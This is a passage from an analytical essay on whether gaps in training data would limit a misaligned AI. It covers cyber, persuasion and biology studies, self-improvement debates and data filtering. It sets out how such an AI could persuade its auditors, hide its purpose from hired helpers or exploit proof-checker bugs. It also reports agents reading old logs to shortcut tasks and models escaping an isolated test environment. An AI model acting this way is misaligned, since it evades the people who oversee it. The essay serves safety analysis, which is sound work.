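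Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates the size of the jump by combining about 15 security tests into a single scale. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The scale draws partly on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models and improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks.

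Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to Project Glasswing, so a bigger search could explain much of the rise. The model found just one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software that people had already examined with other AI tools. Its clearer advantage was fewer false alarms, partly because it could test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

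Missing data offers little protection in software, largely because a misaligned AI could practise on its own copy of a program and test what works. It may still not know how a particular organisation has set up its systems.

### Persuasion

Public text also contains a lot of persuasion, including debates, fundraising appeals and forum threads in which people say they have changed their minds. Persuasion is harder for a model to practice than programming, because testing whether an argument works on someone requires talking to them.

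In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with almost 19,000 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on UK policy, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI that argued for it. The researchers compared the change in rating with the effect of a chat about a non-political subject.

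| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online survey panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of them for eight hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average effect rose by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

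The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Without that limit, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more of these claims had a larger effect, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

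The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from producing a lot of relevant material quickly. It gets the material from pretraining on public text and the speed from fast computers. Nothing in these results suggests that a model needs private data about human psychology to out-argue a debating champion.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

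Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The requests in the experiments were also small, and giving a few pence to a famous charity is much easier than ignoring a security rule at work.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI could persuade the people who audit it. It would matter less there if the persuasive effect faded, because auditors have to be convinced only until they approve the system. However, auditors would expect the system to argue its own case and could check its claims against other evidence. The participants in the experiments had little reason to do either.

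A persuader also needs an opportunity to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 3,160 registered American voters who had spent four weeks with a general-purpose chatbot the researchers built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

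The single open conversation moved opinion on a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth of the open one.

The covert chatbot rarely found an opening, raising basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the chatbot typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them,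 and slightly less willing to recommend it.

Velez and colleagues used existing models with a deliberately restrained instruction, so a system trained for covert persuasion might do better. Their result still suggests that hiding an argument removes most of its persuasive effect. A misaligned AI could instead argue openly for something while hiding its motive. That would avoid the weakness of brief hints, but people could see what it was asking for.

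### Laboratory biology

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practised skill that people cannot fully put into words. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) uses the term more broadly and describes several kinds. Some is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. Some is muscle memory, which only practice can build. Some belongs to a group whose members each know part of the work, and it can disappear when the group breaks up.

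In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, uses historical cases to argue that making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge. Documents alone did not transfer the ability, she argues, even within a single country. When the Soviet Union moved production to a new site, the staff there had detailed instructions but still needed experienced colleagues and several years of work to reproduce the earlier results. Managers who kept teams apart for secrecy also prevented them from learning from one another.

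Jia and colleagues, writing for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think people rely too much on this barrier. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that a beginner can learn the manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a failure that no document covers takes years. The basic skills are also common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Most of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are state programmes that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, so they may overstate how hard it is to make something cruder. However, she also covers the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons and failed.

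None of those programmes had help from AI. The research organisation Active Site tested how much such help matters in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked independently on five tasks that model laboratory work with viruses. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 76 had the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

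Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

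The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people succeeded. Its designers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so it did not test whether beginners could obtain these themselves.

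Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual skill better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Written tests had suggested that AI would help much more. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI answered more than 17% of questions correctly on computer-based biology tests, compared with about 5% for beginners with only the internet. (The paper's figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy is a ratio of odds.) On many of these tests,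 beginners with AI came close to or beat experts' scores.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in tests of this kind no longer provide useful information about models. Recent gains came mainly on the difficult tasks, which are the ones researchers think are relevant to real risks.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the gap between the written tests and the trial was only partly due to beginners knowing what to do but lacking the manual skill to do it. One task included a step that needed no manual skill, choosing the right materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the hands-on work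 looked like the main obstacle.

The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people made their final attempt with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). The whole group's hands-on rate may be lower than 41%, since people who chose correctly may also have worked more carefully.

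The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. Part of what looked like a lack of tacit knowledge was bad information, and that part of the barrier is shrinking as models improve.

Newer models still have trouble with some laboratory judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose the next one. The test is small, and it marks agents against each laboratory's decision, which may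 not have been the only sensible choice.

These results fit Reed's distinction. A scientific paper usually describes the experiments that supported its conclusion and leaves out most of the false starts, so a model that has read millions of papers has seen few records of researchers deciding what to try next. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly notes that the images and charts in papers are selected, so tests built from them may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

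### Running organisations and fighting wars

Libraries are full of business books, political biographies and military histories, but they contain few records of how people actually ran a company or fought a campaign. A useful record would show what a manager knew on a particular day, which options she rejected, what people told her in private, and what happened afterwards. Even a complete record couldn't show what would have happened if she had chosen differently, because nobody can rerun a merger or a battle with one decision changed, the way a programmer can rerun a program with one line changed.

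Reed doubts that predicting every word of one of Robert Caro's political biographies would teach a model how to become president. He is also fairly confident that no AI company has data that would help much in judging which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. He thinks current AI could help people design better drones, but he is highly sceptical that even a much later model could design a superior one from start to finish without advice from the front line or the chance to see its first prototypes crash.

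Some of the missing information doesn't exist until someone acts. Customers, voters and enemies show how they will respond only when they face a real offer, candidate or attack. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks reading strategy advice and planning every round, and his plan is useless within about five minutes of play. He argues from this that AI systems improving one another inside a data centre would not become superintelligent at most things. In a conflict, opponents also change their methods, so even a good record of last year's fighting can mislead.

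Missing records would limit a misaligned AI that wanted to run a large company or win a war. They protect less against sabotage, because damaging an organisation takes much less knowledge than running it well. Organisations also keep partial records of their decisions in emails, meeting notes and project plans, which an AI connected to their files could read. Reed suggests the owners of such data have far more power than they realise, and says Ukraine is already using its data as leverage.

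### Borrowing other people's skill

A misaligned AI may not need a skill itself if it can hire, persuade or instruct someone who has it. Mark Humphries gladly obtained an old diary for a model that was trying to identify an artist, so the model needed no skill with archives or microfilm. It is less clear how far this extends beyond simple errands.

The Active Site trial tested instruction under unfavourable conditions, because the participants had to learn almost everything from scratch. An AI with money could hire trained people instead. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than beginners do, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial also measured how well beginners could get help when they asked for it, whereas an AI directing its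 own project could give its helpers clear instructions without waiting for a good question.

An AI that hires people for their skills still needs some skill to direct them. An employer who cannot tell good laboratory work from bad may pay for months of useless results, and *LabBench* suggests that AI agents are unreliable at deciding what a laboratory should do next. Knowledge that belongs to a team is also harder to buy than one person's expertise, because the AI would have to hire the whole team or wait for a new one to learn to work together.

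People might also refuse to help if they understood the plan. The AI could hide the plan by splitting the work into harmless-looking parts, but workers who don't know a project's purpose are less likely to notice problems with it, and workers who never meet cannot compare results. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that this kind of secrecy held back even well-funded state programmes.

Any helper could also raise the alarm, and the chance that at least one does grows with their number. If each helper independently has a 5% chance of raising the alarm, the overall chance is 40% with ten helpers and 79% with 30. If the AI hides its purpose well enough to reduce each helper's chance to 1%, the overall chance with 30 helpers falls to 26%. But splitting the work into smaller parts usually requires more people, and with 150 helpers at 1% each, the chance rises back to 78%.

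Borrowed skill is therefore most useful to a misaligned AI when a few people can each finish a small job without knowing its purpose. It is much less useful for a long laboratory project, where people have to discuss what went wrong and why.

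## Data that an AI produces or collects for itself

The argument's fourth premise is that an AI cannot quickly obtain the information it lacks without being noticed. It might try by practising, which produces new information about what works, or by running experiments and searching the internet. How much it learns this way depends largely on how hard it is to find out whether an attempt succeeded.

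### Learning from checked attempts

A system that learns without human examples repeats a cycle. It attempts a task, an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the system's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, two of them succeed, and each success earns a reward of 1. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

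$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

The average is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. The software makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these scores. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. This kind of practice therefore works only on tasks the system can already do sometimes, and the tasks have to get harder as it improves.

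A system that plays against itself automatically faces a stronger opponent as it improves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games. Before each move, it searched through many possible continuations. The training software then adjusted AlphaZero's network to prefer the moves the search had favoured and to predict the winner more accurately. Everything AlphaZero learned about good moves was implicit in the rules. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, in the AI news publication Transformer, it mastered chess in only four hours. Thousands of specialised chips generated roughly 20 million games in that time.

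Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same cycle to language models, but people usually collect the problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model set its own problems. The model wrote small programs and turned them into puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or reconstructing a program from examples of what it does. Running the program showed whether an answer was right. The model received no reward for setting a puzzle that it always or never solved, and the most reward for one it solved only occasionally.

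A version with 7 billion parameters improved by about ten percentage points on average across programming and mathematics tests. It gained about 15 points on the mathematics tests alone, even though all the puzzles were about code. The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from trillions of tokens of text and code, most of it written by people.

### Whether practice adds ability

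Practice may only bring out abilities that a model already has from pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained on checked tasks beat their starting models when each had one attempt, but the starting models usually solved more problems when each had hundreds. Practice seemed to make good solutions more likely and attempts less varied, without adding new solutions.

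A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. It will look incompetent on a normal test, although it is able to find the solution.

*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at NVIDIA, reached a different conclusion after training a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some of these tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. AlphaZero is a clearer example because it began with random play and so had no earlier knowledge to bring out. How much practice adds probably depends on how long it lasts and how varied the tasks are.

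This dispute matters less for judging danger than it might seem. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and a system gets each one right half the time. It will complete the plan about once in a million tries. If practice raises its reliability to 95% per step, without teaching it any new steps, it will complete the plan 36% of the time.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematics suits this kind of practice unusually well, because a program can check a proof without observing anything in the world. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version that the program Lean could check followed the next day. The result also settles two other central conjectures. One of them concerns the space needed to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions the year before.

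Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November, shows how little checking a proof depends on understanding it. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later, volunteers certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

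They first confirmed that the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is the Riemann hypothesis. This required human experts, who had already examined the statement carefully. Computers could do most of the rest. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of the independent checkers needed only about 28 minutes for the entire proof.

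MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says Alpöge steered the models' work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one where combining two ideas looked possible. He credits Claude with an important suggestion near the end of the proof. The models had also learned from the mathematical literature, so we can't tell from the proof how much of their skill came from practice with checked results.

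Still, progress was far faster than most people expected. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. It released 706 more results in October. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

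The automatic check must be trustworthy, because a system that learns from a faulty check can learn to exploit the fault. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes this worry in *Riemann con leche* (2026). AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people wondered whether an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. In response to the worry, he built a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the volunteers used it on Alpöge's code. Few other fields have a check that people can make this reliable.

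Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he fears includes building better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him comparing the result to a private company announcing a large stock of partly enriched uranium. Williams thinks this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and code, and that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. These views are compatible, because a wedding plan can't be definitely tested in advance.

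### Proteins and cars

In protein design, a model can propose answers quickly, but checking them requires a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. According to the news site UA.News, about 11% of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests. The models could not have identified these designs with certainty beforehand, or there would have been no reason to make the others.

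An 11% success rate is high enough to be useful. If each design succeeds independently, 26 designs give a 95% chance of at least one that binds, and a laboratory can test many at once. The constraint is the time and work each round takes, because someone has to make the proteins, run the tests and wait for the results. A model practising mathematics could make thousands of attempts while the laboratory was still preparing its first batch. Binding is also only an early step towards a useful drug, and later steps such as trials in patients take far longer.

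Testing is even slower for self-driving cars. AlphaZero played roughly 20 million games in four hours. A single car making 20-minute trips day and night would need about 760 years to complete as many trips, and its early failures would kill people. Transformer cites a case study by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that self-driving cars also learned through practice but took decades because safety and practical considerations limited the speed of each round of learning.

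An AI can practise driving in a simulator without causing real crashes. But unlike the rules of chess, which a chess program has in full, the way a cyclist behaves at a junction isn't known exactly, so a simulator can leave out behaviour that causes accidents.

A misaligned AI that didn't care about safety could practice faster by ignoring safety rules, but it would still have to wait for results in the physical world. Ignoring the rules would also make it more conspicuous, and if it wanted to stay hidden, it would have to avoid failures that people would investigate.

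### Reed's case against the isolated data centre

AI companies are trying to automate their own research. If they succeed, better AI systems could improve AI software faster, which would produce still better systems. This hypothesised process is called a software intelligence explosion if it runs on existing hardware. Most of it could take place inside a data centre, with little contact with the wider economy. The main dispute about self-produced data is whether a system developed this way would be good at most things or only at what it could practise inside the data centre.

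Reed expects the second outcome. He argues that the system would have no way to tell whether it was really improving. A system trying to get better at winning elections, for example, could write a test of campaigning skill and train itself until it scored perfectly, but the test would reflect only its own assumptions about voters. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

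Reed's best evidence comes from software, where automatic checks are supposed to work well. SWE-Bench tests whether AI systems can repair real programs. He says the people who maintain those programs would reject almost half the repairs that automatic graders accept. A model could therefore raise its score without becoming much more useful to a maintainer. If automatic checks are this unreliable for code, they will probably be even less reliable for judging how to run a company.

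Reed also points to the labour behind current training. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI, says each one takes an engineer a week and targets a single observed weakness. If practice on some tasks made models good at many others, he would expect AI companies to have shown it by now. He also doesn't think better sample efficiency would help where the relevant data doesn't exist yet.

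Reed considers the objection that an AI could leave the data centre knowing little about the world but able to learn extremely quickly. He doubts that human or AI researchers could find the best learning method without comparing methods on a varied set of real problems. He concludes that broad superintelligence would require slow, expensive deployment throughout the economy, which he would welcome.

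### Forethought's reply

Forethought answers that Reed's objection confuses a trained system with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both games. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind current language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savanna, yet people use it to learn string theory.

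On this view, the isolated system needs to invent a much better way of learning, rather than master elections or factories. Forethought suggests developing a method on mathematics and code, then testing whether it quickly learns very different digital tasks, such as an online game, specialised accounting software and a government's antiquated computer system. A method that handles such large differences would probably work on physical tasks too, especially if the developers could try it on a few.

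Forethought accepts that data shortages would slow progress, and describes two of them. The first is a "human-quality ceiling", the quality of the best data that developers can readily get from human experts or their existing work. So far, improving data has largely meant collecting what people already know. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Once a system surpasses those experts, it has to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about a task at length and then training on the result. It would also have to set itself harder tasks and check its answers, which is one way to avoid model collapse.

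Forethought calls the second problem a "paradigm tax". Current models understand transformers well partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them. If an AI invented a successor to the transformer, models would have no such material to learn from. One AI-written paper would not be enough, because models still need many varied examples to learn a new idea properly. An AI that had matched human researchers on familiar methods might then fall behind them when working with its own inventions.

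The system could overcome this handicap by writing a large collection of examples or by improving how it learns, either of which would take time and computing power. Forethought thinks this would slow a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because the handicap would be roughly the same for each new advance. Forethought would be surprised if the explosion took more than twice as long as a result.

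### Testing both sides

A calculation shows how much the conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. Suppose that, without data shortages, the first of several equal advances would take 12 months and each later one would take two-thirds as long as the one before.

| Advance | No data shortage | Every advance takes 1.5 times as long | Handicap grows by half with each advance |
|---|---|---|---|
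| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |

With a constant handicap, the first four advances take about 43 months instead of 29, and progress still accelerates. With a growing handicap (1.5 times as long, then 2.25 times, and so on), the acceleration disappears. Forethought's reasoning about the paradigm tax is fairly convincing here, since every new method would arrive without a library of human writing. It is harder to be confident about the ceiling. Hard tasks may remain easy to set and check in mathematics, but a good research strategy may take longer to recognise as research becomes more advanced.

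Forethought's examples of transfer are also somewhat selective. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for both chess and Go because both games have exact rules and a clear winner, which driving lacks. The transformer needed huge collections of images before it could learn to recognise or produce them. The examples support the claim that one learning method can work in many fields, but not that it can do so without new data. Forethought accepts that new data would be needed after the explosion. It proposes having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear cameras, which would produce over 300 years of experience per job in four months.

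Reed is probably right that an AI couldn't learn from any simulation how voters will react to a candidate who doesn't exist yet. But a human campaign manager doesn't know that in advance either, and learns it during the campaign. Reed needs to show that an AI can't develop the general ability to learn in this way inside a data centre, and he offers mainly scepticism in support.

He says human learning evolved through a diverse set of real problems, while Forethought says it transferred to problems that humans never faced during their evolution. Both are right about evolution, which suggests that a learner needs a rich environment, but not necessarily the one where it will later work. Nobody knows whether a data centre's digital tasks are rich enough.

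Reed also told Transformer that data would slow the automation of AI research, because that research involves skills such as managing huge computer clusters and judging which experiments are worth running. He suspects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, said that trying to scale up too quickly would "just produce slop".

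Neither side claims that data shortages make superintelligence impossible. Transformer observes that they disagree far more about when it will arrive than whether it will. Even Forethought's quick route to real-world skill depends on thousands of people agreeing to record their work. Those people would know about the cameras, but if the system were misaligned, they might have no reason to suspect that the project was more than an ordinary commercial one.

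### Patel's change of view

Patel was a sceptic in this dispute for most of 2026. In his June essay he stressed how much more data models need than people, and he thought training would require huge numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. On 13 November he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps a couple of months. He expects AI systems to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

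Patel acknowledges the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI systems have become good at proving things but have shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method improves a model, which they can measure. Persistent trial and error, combined with wide knowledge of what others have tried, may be enough for AI research.

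He also cites evidence that the process has begun. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on clearly defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but METR's finding covers clearly defined tasks, which are the easiest to check.

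In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel responds to Cindy Wu's argument that the hard part is defining a measure that a system can pursue without gaming it. He suggests measuring a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. These are better measures than a test the system invents about its own political skill. But video games and mathematics have definite rules, so high scores would do little to answer Reed's doubts about elections and companies.

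Patel also argues that AI researchers, who need not be experts in any other field, made most of the improvements in public pretraining data through better filtering and synthetic data. An automated researcher could presumably do the same work. This answers part of Reed's case, but not Patel's own point from June about the experts who demonstrate particular jobs after pretraining. He concedes that GPT-6 cannot work as his video editor, though it can solve famous mathematical problems. His forecast depends on automated researchers inventing a way to learn such jobs from much less data, as Forethought also hopes they will.

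Other informed people are less convinced. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that AI systems will become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, but doubts that this will make the models themselves very different. In a debate that Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

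### Finding the rules of an invented world

ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, has tested whether AI systems can learn from experiments they design themselves. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those on Earth, so a model could not succeed by recalling textbook knowledge.

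ARIA built a system called Albert, in which a language model plays several roles in turn. The model makes initial observations, proposes hypotheses and possible experiments, chooses the most useful experiment, and runs it with three to six simulated instruments. It repeats this process until it decides it has found all the rules or 24 hours have passed.

With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world and all but one of the causal relationships. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found every causal relationship but only two of the chemistry rules. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five rules. GPT-5.5 therefore found at most about 18 of the 25 or so rules. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

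ARIA's scoring was generous. It reported the best of three runs in each world and did not penalise false rules, so a model that submitted five true laws and five false ones would get full marks, even though half the list would mislead anyone who relied on it. The simulated instruments also responded immediately and never broke. The results show that models can discover unfamiliar rules when experiments are easy, which counts against the idea that they can only repeat what people have written. But they provide little evidence about how models would cope with a contaminated sample.

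In a second test, Albert had to combine 40 base compounds into the best possible material, and every experiment reduced its score. ARIA let it write its own analysis programs and keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs. Neither helped much on average, and writing programs sometimes led to long debugging sessions. When experiments carry a penalty, better tools for analyzing results don't necessarily reduce the number of experiments a system needs.

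Some agents also found information that ARIA had not meant to provide. In early runs, when old logs or shared folders were visible, they sometimes tried to read about previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. ARIA considers this reasonable, since old logs are useful evidence, but had to isolate the runs to get meaningful results. An agent trying to solve a problem will often look for an existing answer first, even if it isn't misaligned.

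### Access to the internet

Developers give many AI agents internet access, so these agents don't have to look for gaps in their isolation. Companies routinely use agents to read websites, find software and send messages. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models under test had reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Developers therefore cannot assume that an isolated system will remain isolated.

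Old public text is probably the least valuable thing on the internet for a model with broad pretraining. It benefits more from current information, such as which version of a program an organisation uses, who has recently changed jobs, or whether anyone has responded to a message. An agent can also buy services and ask people for help, which gives it some access to skills and places outside the network.

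This weakens the fourth premise most in digital work, where an agent can practise on private copies of software and its searches may look like those of many other agents. CSIS similarly notes that cyber operations take place entirely online, while harmful biology projects still depend on physical materials and experiments. Internet access can help an AI order materials or find a laboratory, but the AI would still have to wait for cells to grow.

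Reed finds it reassuring that AI systems would have to learn through deployment, which is slow. But deployment also puts systems inside the companies whose private records they lack. The companies would give them the data, so there would be no theft to notice. If one of these systems needed an unusual laboratory material, it would still have to order it from a supplier, who could refuse or ask what it was for.

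## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model on purpose

If an AI can't use information it lacks, developers should be able to make it safer by withholding information. Several research groups have tried this, mostly with biology and mostly to stop people from misusing a model. They create the knowledge gap that the argument's third premise assumes, then measure how much ability the model loses and how easily that ability comes back.

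### How filtering works

Pretraining data filtering means removing documents on chosen subjects before training a model, so that it never learns them. Developers usually start with a list of words that are common in dangerous documents and rare elsewhere. Checking a huge collection against the list takes little compute, but the list also catches harmless documents, such as a news report on a flu outbreak. A classifier, a small AI model trained to sort documents, can then pick out the flagged documents that really cover the subject. The developers delete these, often replace them with harmless text, and train a model from scratch on the result.

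Refusal training, which is more common, teaches a finished model to turn down dangerous requests but leaves the knowledge in its parameters. People keep finding wordings that get the model to answer anyway. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, people can also train it to stop refusing.

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge after training by adjusting the model's parameters until it does badly on the subject. This tends to hide the knowledge more than remove it. Rathi and Radford explain in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that a few steps of further training on the subject can bring the ability back.

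These differences matter even more when the model itself is the danger. A model that refuses to give users a dangerous procedure could still carry it out. Filtering keeps the model from learning the procedure from its training text, so it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of filtering, described in *Deep Ignorance*. They used an AI model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The filter flagged between 8% and 9.4% of documents, depending on the stage of training.

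The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from the unfiltered text, and a "strong filter" model learned from text with the flagged documents removed. For a "weak filter" model, they applied the word list alone to the first 500 billion tokens and had a classifier review the flagged documents in the last 50 billion. The review cut the share removed there from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

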